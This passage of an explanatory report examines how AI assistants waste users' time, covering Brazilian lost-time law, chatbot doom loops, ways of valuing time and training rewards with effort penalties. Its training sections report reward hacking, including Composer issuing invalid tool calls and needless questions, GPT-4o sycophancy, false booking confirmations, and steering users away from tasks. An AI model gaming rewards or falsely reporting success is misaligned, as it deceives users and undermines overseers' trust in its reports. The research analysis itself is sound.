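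Courts began to accept the idea around 2012, according to Mata. In 2017, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional cases, ruled that a retailer had to help customers get faulty goods repaired instead of leaving them to find the manufacturer's repair shop. In 2019, it ruled that a bank owed collective damages for breaking legal limits on queues. The bank had chosen not to meet the required standard, and the court held that this wasted a resource belonging to society. The trial judge had awarded 200,000 reais in damages, but a state court had removed them.

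The same court has since made it harder to claim damages for lost time. Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Paraná's *Incidente de Resolução de Demandas Repetitivas nº 0004471-77.2019.8.16.0000* (2024) quotes that court's binding ruling from April 2024 that exceeding a legal time limit for bank service does not in itself prove moral damage, the Brazilian term for non-financial injury. The customer in that case had not shown how the queue harmed him, and the court considered the wait an everyday annoyance.

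Successful consumer claims for lost time are now unusual in at least one Brazilian state. Felker, Brizzi and Richter (2025), in *A tutela jurídica do tempo do consumidor e seus desafios*, examined 81 rulings from roughly the first half of 2024 in Rio Grande do Sul that mentioned the doctrine.

| Outcome | Rulings |
|---|---|
| The court discussed the doctrine but refused payment | 68 |
| The court awarded money | 7 |
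| The court rejected the doctrine | 4 |
| The court did not reach the question, for procedural reasons | 2 |

Most of the 68 customers lost because they could not prove that the problem had disrupted their lives. Even in the seven successful cases, lost time only supported other grounds for payment. Felker and colleagues suggest that judges should also consider whether the supplier had an adequate way of handling complaints, since customers can rarely document their lost hours. They also suggest that regulators could set fixed payments, as the European Union does for certain flight problems. A bill from Contarato (2022), *Projeto de Lei n° 2856, de 2022*, would add protection of time to Brazil's consumer code.

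The person with the spreadsheet would probably win no compensation in a Brazilian court. Losing seven minutes looks like an everyday annoyance, and the supplier didn't ignore a complaint. Someone who spent days trying to cancel a subscription through a chatbot that kept changing the subject would have a much better case. Even a free chatbot might be covered, because Brazilian consumer law includes services that people pay for indirectly. Mata gives the example of supermarket car parks, which are free but attract customers.

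### Chatbot "doom loops"

The CFPB used the term "doom loop" for a chatbot that keeps giving repetitive, unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. It found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and estimated that about 37% of the population had interacted with one in 2022. It lists wasted time and feeling stuck and frustrated as bad outcomes, alongside wrong information and extra fees.

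In one complaint, a debt collector was demanding money from someone who said they owed nothing, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. Another customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Complaints like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because people who get a quick answer have no reason to write to a regulator. Bank chatbots in 2023 were also much cruder than current assistants, and many only matched keywords to prepared replies.

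The CFPB also cites an estimate that chatbots save companies about 70 cents per customer interaction. If a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, 70 cents equals about two minutes of it. A chatbot that takes three minutes longer than a human agent would save the bank about 70 cents but cost the customer $1 in time, leaving the two worse off overall.

The CFPB then planned new rules against doom loops, and Consumer Reports sent it recommendations. The bureau's priorities changed after the Trump administration took over, and by spring 2025 it had withdrawn more than a dozen final and proposed rules and nearly 70 guidance documents. According to Mayer Brown's *Regulatory Rollback and Lingering Limbo* (2026), the bureau's head, Russell Vought, still wanted to close it, although it had continued some work.

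By contrast, California passed a law on customer service chatbots on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). From 1 January, businesses must try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). The California State Assembly, in its analysis of an earlier version, described the bill as covering private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and called the problem "chatbot purgatory". Business groups opposed the bill. In a joint letter about another draft, CalChamber (2026) objected that it was not even limited to paid services. The European Union has also adopted rules that will let shoppers ask for a human instead of a chatbot (Wilson, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*).

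These rules limit the loss instead of compensating people for it, so a customer doesn't have to prove how losing a quarter of an hour affected their life. Most of the Brazilian claims failed for lack of such proof.

### Objections to calling it harm

Users bear more responsibility for lost time when it is easier to leave and when the company is more honest about failure rates. People choose to use assistants and can usually stop. The person with the spreadsheet could have closed the chat after the first bad formula, so it seems odd to say that the company harmed them by letting them try twice more. This is a fairly strong objection to counting lost time as a harm when someone opens a chatbot out of curiosity. It is weaker when people misjudge their chances, as METR's developers did when they thought AI was speeding them up, and it barely applies to someone whose bank offers no alternative.

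Another objection is that most users gain on balance. In the earlier example of a 20-minute task, 875 users out of 1,000 saved a total of 12,000 minutes, and the other 125 lost 1,500. Whether the savings make up for the losses depends on whether the same people lose time on every task. If failures are random, someone who did ten such tasks would save 105 minutes on average, and fewer than one person in 1,000 would lose time overall. Most people would accept that gamble. But if the assistant always fails the same 125 people, perhaps because of their language, they lose 12 minutes on every task and get nothing from other people's savings. A company therefore needs to know whether losses are concentrated before it can use the average gain as a defence.

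Some philosophers object to adding up trivial losses, at least when the total is weighed against a serious harm. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable.

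Converting the lost time to money makes the problem more obvious. At $20 an hour, a billion people who each lose a minute a week together lose time worth about $333 million each week. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the lost time would be equivalent to about 26 deaths a week. Few people would accept that a chatbot's slow answers are as bad as a plane crash every month or two.

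Defenders of adding up small losses reply that societies already trade small amounts of time against lives. A lower speed limit would prevent some deaths, and governments reject it partly because it would delay millions of drivers. Both sides could accept a company adding up minutes to decide which of two faults to fix first, since this compares small losses with each other and not with injuries. Some individual losses, such as a lost week, matter even without being added to others.

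The last objection is that if "harm" covers both a useless formula and help with building a weapon, people may stop paying attention to the word. A company could also hide a few serious incidents in a long list of minor ones. These risks are a good reason to keep serious harms and minor losses in separate categories, but they don't justify leaving the minor losses unmeasured. Brazilian judges similarly distinguish everyday annoyance from damage that deserves compensation, though they haven't made the boundary very clear.

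A reasonable compromise is to call all wasted time a cost, and to call it a harm only when the loss is large for that person and they could not reasonably have avoided it. Losing an afternoon to a doom loop would usually count as a harm, but getting three bad formulas would not. Most of the breakdowns in the studies of coding agents would probably count only as costs.

### Putting a price on an hour

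To compare lost time with the expense of fixing a fault, a company has to convert the time into money. The simplest method is to multiply the hours by the person's wage, sometimes adding pensions and other benefits. This makes sense for paid work, where the employer has bought the time. Economists often value free time at a fraction of income. The US Department of Transportation, for example, generally values an hour of personal time on local trips at half the median household's hourly income.

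The alternative is to measure *willingness to pay*, the amount of money people would give up to save time. Researchers can ask people directly or observe whether they pay for a faster road or a quicker delivery. This can capture frustration as well as time, because people will pay more to avoid an infuriating half hour than a dull one. A company that used such a value and then added a separate amount for frustration could count some of the frustration twice.

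Valuing time by wages or by willingness to pay tends to count poor people's time for less. Wages do this directly, and they give no clear value for the time of someone who is retired or out of work. Willingness to pay has the same bias because people with little money can't offer much, however badly they need the time. Someone with two jobs and a child to collect may have fewer hours to spare than a wealthy customer who would pay far more to save one.

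In this invented example, a bank's chatbot has two faults, each affecting 1,000 customers, and the bank can fix only one this month.

| | Fault in the investment service | Fault in the overdraft service |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage of the customers affected | $60 an hour | $12 an hour |
| Time lost by each customer | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time lost | 83 hours | 333 hours |
| Value at the customers' own wages | $5,000 | $4,000 |
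| Value at $25 an hour for everyone | $2,083 | $8,333 |

If the bank valued time by customers' wages, it would fix the investment service first, even though the overdraft customers lose four times as much time. If it valued everyone's hour equally, it would help the overdraft customers first. Transport planners often use a single average value for leisure time for this reason. To decide which fault to fix first, the bank could also compare the hours lost without converting them to money.

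None of these figures include other losses caused by the delay. If an overdraft customer also pays a $30 fee because the chatbot kept them from reaching anyone, the bank should add the fee to the figure. Lost earnings are harder to account for. Mata describes an example by other Brazilian lawyers in which a shop assistant stuck in a bank queue misses her sales target and loses her commission. They would let her claim separately for the commission and the lost time. But if the bank has already valued her time at her normal earnings, including commission, adding the lost commission would count the same loss twice.

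### Who loses the most time

An average can hide large differences between users. Shelby and colleagues cite research on speech recognition in which the software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap in wasted time could be larger, because a moderate difference in errors can become a large difference in attempts. Suppose a five-word command works only if the software recognises every word, and each word fails independently at these rates. The command would work 12% of the time for Black speakers and 35% for white speakers, so Black speakers would need almost nine attempts on average, compared with about three for white speakers. This calculation exaggerates the current problem, since real assistants often cope with a misheard word and speech recognition has improved since that research.

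The speakers may also adapt in ways that hide the problem. Shelby and colleagues quote research in which one person said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." If that works, the log shows a successful request but not the extra effort.

Language can cause similar trouble in text. The CFPB notes that chatbots trained on a limited range of dialects are harder to use for people with limited English. PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reports that the CFPB also found older customers might get stuck in loops without reaching a person. Advice to reword a question does little for someone who can't think of another way to phrase it in English.

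For some disabled people, each attempt takes longer, even if the assistant fails no more often. Suppose most users need one minute to reword a request, but someone who types with a switch needs six. Three rewordings would take most users three minutes and this person 18. A count of failed attempts would miss that difference. The same person may also gain the most from an assistant that works, because it can save them a great deal of typing, so making the assistant less capable or withdrawing it would be a bad way to protect them.

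People who can't reach a human have no alternative when the assistant fails. They keep losing time until they solve the problem, give up or miss a deadline. The formula for expected time assumes that most users stop after a few failures and do the task by hand. A bank customer can't reverse a payment by hand, so the formula would underestimate the customer's loss.

A colleague can also lose time, as in Glyph's example of the two developers. In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. About 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took just under two hours to deal with. The researchers used these employees' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each person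 affected.

These numbers depend on people's memories and on their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. The survey also can't show how much time those colleagues' bad work would have wasted without AI. But the problem is real. If someone saves an hour by sending an unchecked report and the recipient spends two hours fixing it, together they lose an hour. The recipient didn't choose to use the assistant, so the first objection to calling lost time a harm doesn't apply to them.

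### A total, a rate or a count of people

Once a company has measured the minutes its users lost, it can summarise them as a total, as a rate per user, or as the number of people who lost more than some threshold. The choice can change which product looks worst. These three invented assistants have different patterns of lost time over one month.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
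| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Pattern of losses | Everyone loses 1 minute | 5,000 people lose 2 hours each, the rest nothing | Everyone loses 4 minutes |
| Total | **1,000,000 minutes** | 600,000 minutes | 400,000 minutes |
| Rate per user | 1 minute | 0.6 minutes | **4 minutes** |
| People who lost more than an hour | 0 | **5,000** | 0 |

The total time lost is the best guide to how much time a repair could save, but it rises with the number of users. A company could halve the waste per person, triple its users and report a total 50% higher than before. Time lost per person is a fairer way to compare large and small products. It can still fall without the product getting better, for instance if the people with the worst problems leave.

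Only the count of people who lost more than an hour shows that some of B's users had a terrible month. It also avoids the philosophical objection to adding up trivial losses, because a minute lost by each of a million people isn't counted. Its weakness is that a person who loses 61 minutes counts as much as one who loses 20 hours, so a company could improve its figure by cutting many people's losses from 61 minutes to 59 without helping the person who lost 20 hours. Using several thresholds, such as 15 minutes, an hour and a day, would make that harder to do.

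The count is also the hardest to collect. A company can estimate a total from a random sample of conversations, but to discover that someone lost 15 minutes on each of five days, it has to link that person's conversations. Privacy protections tend to remove such links. A panel of volunteers could supply them, but it would need enough people from the groups that lose the most time. Otherwise the panel could include no one above the threshold even if thousands of the product's users are above it.

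## Training assistants to waste less time

A company that can estimate how much time its assistant wastes could use the estimate in training. The simplest way is to subtract the user's effort from the training reward:

Reward = task success − λ × user effort

Task success is a score from 0 to 1. The company could measure effort in minutes, messages, or the amount of text the user has to read and write. The weight λ (lambda) is how much success the company would give up to save the user one unit of effort. If effort is in minutes and λ is 0.05, a minute counts as much as five percentage points in the chance of success.

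### Asking or guessing

The weight matters most when a request leaves something out, because the assistant can then either guess or ask. Suppose the user needs two minutes to read and check an answer, and a question beforehand adds one more. In one invented case, the request is vague, and asking raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%. In another, the request is nearly complete, and asking raises it only from 88% to 90%. The table gives the expected reward, with the better choice in bold.

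| Weight per minute (λ) | Vague request: guess | Vague request: ask | Nearly complete request: guess | Nearly complete request: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.88 | **0.90** |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.75** | **0.78** | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | **−0.20** | −0.30 | **0.08** | −0.30 |

With no penalty for taking the user's time, the model learns to ask a question every time, even when asking takes a minute and improves the result by only two percentage points. With a weight of 0.05, it asks only about the vague request, and with 0.4, it always guesses. A weight of 0.4 is too heavy because asking and guessing both score below zero on the vague request, so a model that can refuse immediately would learn to do that instead.

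These figures leave out the time a user loses after a wrong answer. If that is five minutes, guessing at the vague request takes four minutes on average and asking takes 3.5. Asking is then better at any weight, because it succeeds more often and takes less time. A penalty that covers only the current reply would discourage the questions that save time later.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

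Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, built a reward that looks ahead. For each reply the assistant might give, a language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and continues the conversation for up to two more turns. The researchers run three such continuations and average their scores. Each score adds up three terms:

- **Task success**, such as the share of tests that the finished code passes.
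- **A length penalty**, which is λ times the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Interactivity**, a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model.

In one example, a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply provided code, but the code also changed everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. Another reply asked what the user needed. The first reply scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but the second had a much higher look-ahead score because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

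The length penalty is only a rough proxy for time. For code and maths, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens and does not increase with further text. A top interactivity rating can also cancel the whole penalty, so a long conversation can still score well.

Wu and colleagues then tested the trained model with 201 real people, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants worked with a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), the same model instructed to ask questions, or the version trained with the new reward. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained version, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. They also spent 15.6% less time than with the model instructed to ask questions, which one participant complained "asked me the same questions over and over."

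The time saving is encouraging, but the study required everyone to take at least eight turns, so it couldn't show whether a better assistant lets people finish in fewer turns. Nobody wrote without AI, so it also couldn't show whether using an assistant took longer than writing without one. Training also led to some needless questions. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

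### Penalising turns and message length

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method with a more explicit effort penalty. The assistant writes a draft that the user doesn't see, predicts the user's response, and revises the draft up to three times if it predicts dissatisfaction. The reward is the task score minus 0.01 times an effort score between 0 and 1. The number of turns makes up 50% of the effort score, the length of the assistant's messages 40%, and that of the user's messages 10%.

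Even the most laborious conversation therefore loses only as much reward as it would from a drop of one percentage point in task success. This small penalty can still affect training because the method compares several conversations about the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards. If all of them succeed equally, their rewards differ only by the effort penalty.

| | Maths | Coding | Writing |
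|---|---|---|---|
| Task score with the penalty | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Task score without it | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| User replies with the penalty | 2.24 | 2.57 | 3.89 |
| User replies without it | 2.23 | 2.98 | 5.00 |

The writing score measures overlap with a reference article, so it isn't comparable with the other two. Without the penalty, every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit for a gain of 0.1 points. The penalty reduced the number of user replies by 22% in writing and 14% in coding, but didn't reduce it in maths. It may have lowered the maths and coding scores slightly, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

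Zeng and colleagues also trained a simpler assistant on the same reward, without the drafting and predicting. In coding and writing, its conversations ended after the first program or draft, so it never used feedback. It needed the fewest turns and would have looked the most efficient if only turns were counted. When its first program failed a test, its average score stayed at 30.0, whereas the full method went on to reach 46.2. The penalty didn't fix this problem, but it didn't cause it, since the original model behaved the same way before training.

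When the researchers changed the training so that the model kept asking questions, its task score fell in all three areas. All the users were simulated, so it isn't known how many minutes the method would save a real person.

### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, trains its model Composer on real users. In a March 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor therefore releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it against standard tests. A new version can be ready in about five hours.

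Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users at the same time. The training produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post doesn't specify whether these are relative changes. If they are, and 100 of every 1,000 replies used to get a dissatisfied follow-up, about 97 would get one now. This gain is modest, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many such gains.

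Users can send fewer dissatisfied follow-ups because the model does better work or because it avoids work that might go badly. Cursor caught two cases of the second kind, both examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

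The second was asking needless questions. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question scores higher, and so does asking another. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward until the edit rate was stable. The post doesn't explain how. One way would be to penalize each question for the minute it takes, as in the earlier table.

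Jackson and colleagues think live training also makes cheating easier to catch, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, while in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. They also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture what users want. Users are also good at noticing that an agent won't edit their code, but much worse at noticing an error that looks like a success.

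### Hiding frustration without saving time

A model can reduce visible frustration without saving users time, by flattering them, claiming that a failed task succeeded, or discouraging complaints. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on people's preferences, explains why a good fit to past data doesn't prevent this. In ordinary logs, a conversation without complaints is probably more likely to have gone well. Training then changes the conversations and favours any reply that scores highly, including replies for which a lack of complaints no longer suggests that the conversation went well.

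Some training signals are easy to exploit. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a score that drops when a user's follow-up contains a word like "redo" or "incorrect" and rises for "thanks" or "continue". The system uses the score only to learn which of a user's stored preferences to bring up, which is fairly harmless. If the score were used to train the replies themselves, a model could raise it by stopping halfway through every answer so that users had to type "continue".

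**Flattery.** On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

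The checks before release also failed. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had just rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good.

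Thumbs ratings were one of several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much damage they did on their own. Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence.

**False claims of success.** Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to make bookings, such as flights, but its booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error. After training, it would falsely confirm the booking, carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

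The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead. That behavior is harder to detect because someone who gives up on a trip has nothing to complain about, and the conversation is short.

In another setting, the assistant advised simulated users who were tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. It learned to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

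Williams and colleagues designed these settings so that bad behaviour would earn the best ratings, and the models are now old. The results show what this kind of training can do, but not how often such behaviour occurs in real products. Still, a false report of success can fool even a user who isn't gullible, because nobody in the chat can see the booking system. The raters in the *GAUGE* study were similarly pleased with an agent that wrongly reported changing every T-shirt order.

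In 2025, Meta trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions that gave this signal different weights with a third that ignored it.

| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
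| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes to users who had just said hello. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A company that measured wasted time by conversation length or the number of complaints might have counted these changes as an improvement.

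Users can also show less distress because they reveal less. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues studied a mental health chatbot called Ash. When they chose replies only for how likely the user was to agree, simulated users wrote shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. They attribute this to people opening up less, not to feeling better. A count of angry messages could likewise fall if users gave up explaining what was wrong.

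### Good ratings for advice that people regret

Real users sometimes give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude.ai conversations for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that the assistant leads someone to hold false beliefs, adopt judgments that aren't really their own or act against their values. One example is a user who asks for a message to an estranged relative and sends it word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked.

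The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice or adopted the assistant's judgment, and these users often showed signs of regret. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and apparently still held it.

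People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. But the pattern matters for effort penalties, because getting a finished message without having to answer any questions takes about as little effort from the user as possible. A reward that combined approval with saved time would favour such a message on both counts, even if the user would have been better off spending ten minutes deciding what they wanted to say.

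A reward based on more considered preferences may be less risky. The same team tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much.

### Target or guardrail

These failures could be a reason to keep wasted time out of the reward and use it only as a *guardrail metric*, which a company watches and doesn't allow to get worse but doesn't try to improve through training. There are also good arguments for including it in the reward.

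The case for training on users' time directly is that leaving it out of the reward sets λ to zero. Training will then favor a tiny improvement no matter how much of the user's time it takes, as it did when every writing conversation ran to six turns. A guardrail can stop a release from being worse than the last one, but if the last one wasted ten minutes a day, the next can waste ten as well. Rewards that ignore time can also be gamed, so leaving it out doesn't make training safe.

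Users' reactions may also contain information that is hard to get any other way. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, another model asked to pick the better revision often chose the wrong one. A company that relied only on model judges could therefore miss what its users were telling it. The results on real conversations are less reliable than those on deliberately damaged answers, which also favoured feedback, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a real conversation's problem had been fixed.

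*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such messages without a separate reward model. If a user objects, "I said YES or NO only," the method compares how likely each word of the model's original answer is before and after the objection is added to the model's input. Words that become less likely are probably the mistake. This provides more detail than a thumbs-down. However, in an earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on feedback improved results on an easy set of test questions but not on a harder one.

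A measure is most informative before anyone trains on it, which is the argument for using it as a guardrail. Han and colleagues built a model to predict Love reactions and tested it on ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained to earn them. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the reactions those versions received. They suggest using the model to block bad releases, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. After Meta trained on the same signal, Love reactions increased but helpfulness fell.

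The line between the two uses isn't sharp. Zhu and colleagues had a model choose the best of several candidate replies based on a mix of predicted user behaviours. The predicted chance that the user would come back rose by 1 percentage point with two candidates and by 3.7 points with 64, with no sign of levelling off. Choosing among many options is a form of optimisation, so a company that tests 64 candidate releases and ships the one with the fewest complaints has made complaints a target. It would be safer to set a pass mark in advance and use other criteria to choose among the versions that pass.

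The same study gives some support for direct training, as long as the reward is broad. Training on a mixture of 26 signals avoided the worst effects of training on one alone, and in a live test the resulting model brought more users back. But when the researchers trained on that mixture with a more powerful method, replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much, and simulated users disengaged more. Return visits are also an ambiguous sign for most assistants, since people may come back because the product is useful or because their problem is still unsolved.

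### Which design prevents which failure

The failed booking shows that a reward has to include the time a user loses after the chat. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.05 per minute of the user's time. If the assistant admits the failure, the user spends three minutes in the chat and ten more booking elsewhere. If it falsely confirms the booking, the user spends two minutes in the chat and later loses an hour at the airport. Counting only the chat, the false confirmation gets the smaller penalty, 0.10 compared with 0.15. Counting all the lost time, it gets the larger one, 3.10 compared with 0.65.

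| What the reward counts | Admits the failure | Falsely confirms the booking |
|---|---|---|
| The user's satisfaction and time in the chat | −0.15 | **0.90** |
| Whether the booking exists and time in the chat | −0.15 | **−0.10** |
| Whether the booking exists and all the time lost | **−0.65** | −3.10 |

Checking the booking system removes most of the benefit of lying, but the lie still scores slightly higher because it is quicker. Honesty scores higher only when the reward also counts the hour the user loses later or includes a separate penalty for false claims. An *outcome-grounded reward*, which depends on the checked result instead of the user's reaction, therefore works best with a *delayed signal*, such as a follow-up a week later. The company can then use a *held-out measure*, which it never uses in training, to check for problems the other two missed.

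| Failure | Design that helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery improves ratings | Reward checked results and keep ratings held out | Conversations with no result to check |
| False claims of success | Check the outcome and count time lost later | Errors that nobody discovers |
| Ending the chat or talking users out of the task | Count unfinished tasks as failures and look for later retries | Retries that privacy rules make impossible to link |
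| Avoiding the score on hard tasks | Include every attempt, even those that end in an error | Tasks that people no longer bring |
| Needless questions | Charge for the user's time and look ahead to later turns | Users for whom each reply takes unusually long |
| Advice that people regret | Ask for a rating after they have acted | People who still believe something false |
| Bad treatment of a small group | Hold out separate results for different groups | Groups too small to measure |

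Delayed signals arrive too late to guide a model that is updated every five hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this to matter less as agents take on longer jobs, because users will respond less often but will be judging finished work. A company could also update quickly on checked outcomes and use the delayed results to correct the weights every month or so.

Time is a better candidate for a training target than frustration, at least for tasks whose results software can check. If the reward already depends on a working booking or a passing test, a model can do little to reduce the measured time except finish the task sooner. It has many ways to make people look less annoyed, so complaints, swearing and ratings are better used as guardrails than as targets. Even a time penalty is risky for tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord, where nothing can confirm that the result is good. The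 penalty should be light in those cases, because users spend the least time when they send the letter without reading it.

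## Wasted time in safety reports and incident rules

AI companies publish safety documents when they release major models, and new laws require them to report serious incidents to governments. A company could include an estimate of wasted time in either the safety documents or the incident reports. The legal definitions of an incident almost entirely exclude lost time, but the safety documents contain a few closely related measures.

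### What counts as a reportable incident

California's SB 53 covers the developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
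- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

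Lost time alone can't meet this definition. In the earlier example, a billion people who each lose a minute a week lose time worth more than $1 billion within four weeks, but their time isn't property and their separate delays aren't a single incident. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop has arguably evaded its user's control, but this meets the definition only if it contributes to mass injury or enormous damage. Falsely claiming to have finished a task doesn't normally fit the fourth category either, because the claim misleads the user, not the developer, and doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

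New York has amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the same four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "significant drops in accuracy" and "temporary system downtime" as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A sudden decline in an assistant's performance could therefore count as an incident or malfunction,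 but the company would have to report it only if it led to one of the listed harms. Ordinary frustration would not qualify as harm to health, since the guidance counts a psychological disease only if it is serious enough to impair significant life activities.

Lost time could still matter indirectly. If a hospital's AI system stalled for an hour and a patient died because of the delay, the death would make the malfunction reportable. In extreme cases, a system that wasted more of some people's time than others' might also count. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable breach of rights is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A system that kept making one ethnic group start again might qualify because of the discrimination, rather than the lost time, if it significantly interfered with their rights on a large scale.

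Most assistants fall outside this duty anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It will apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules, which are more relevant to chatbots. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the reporting categories for these models, which are similar to the four above but also include serious cybersecurity breaches, and lost time is not on the list.

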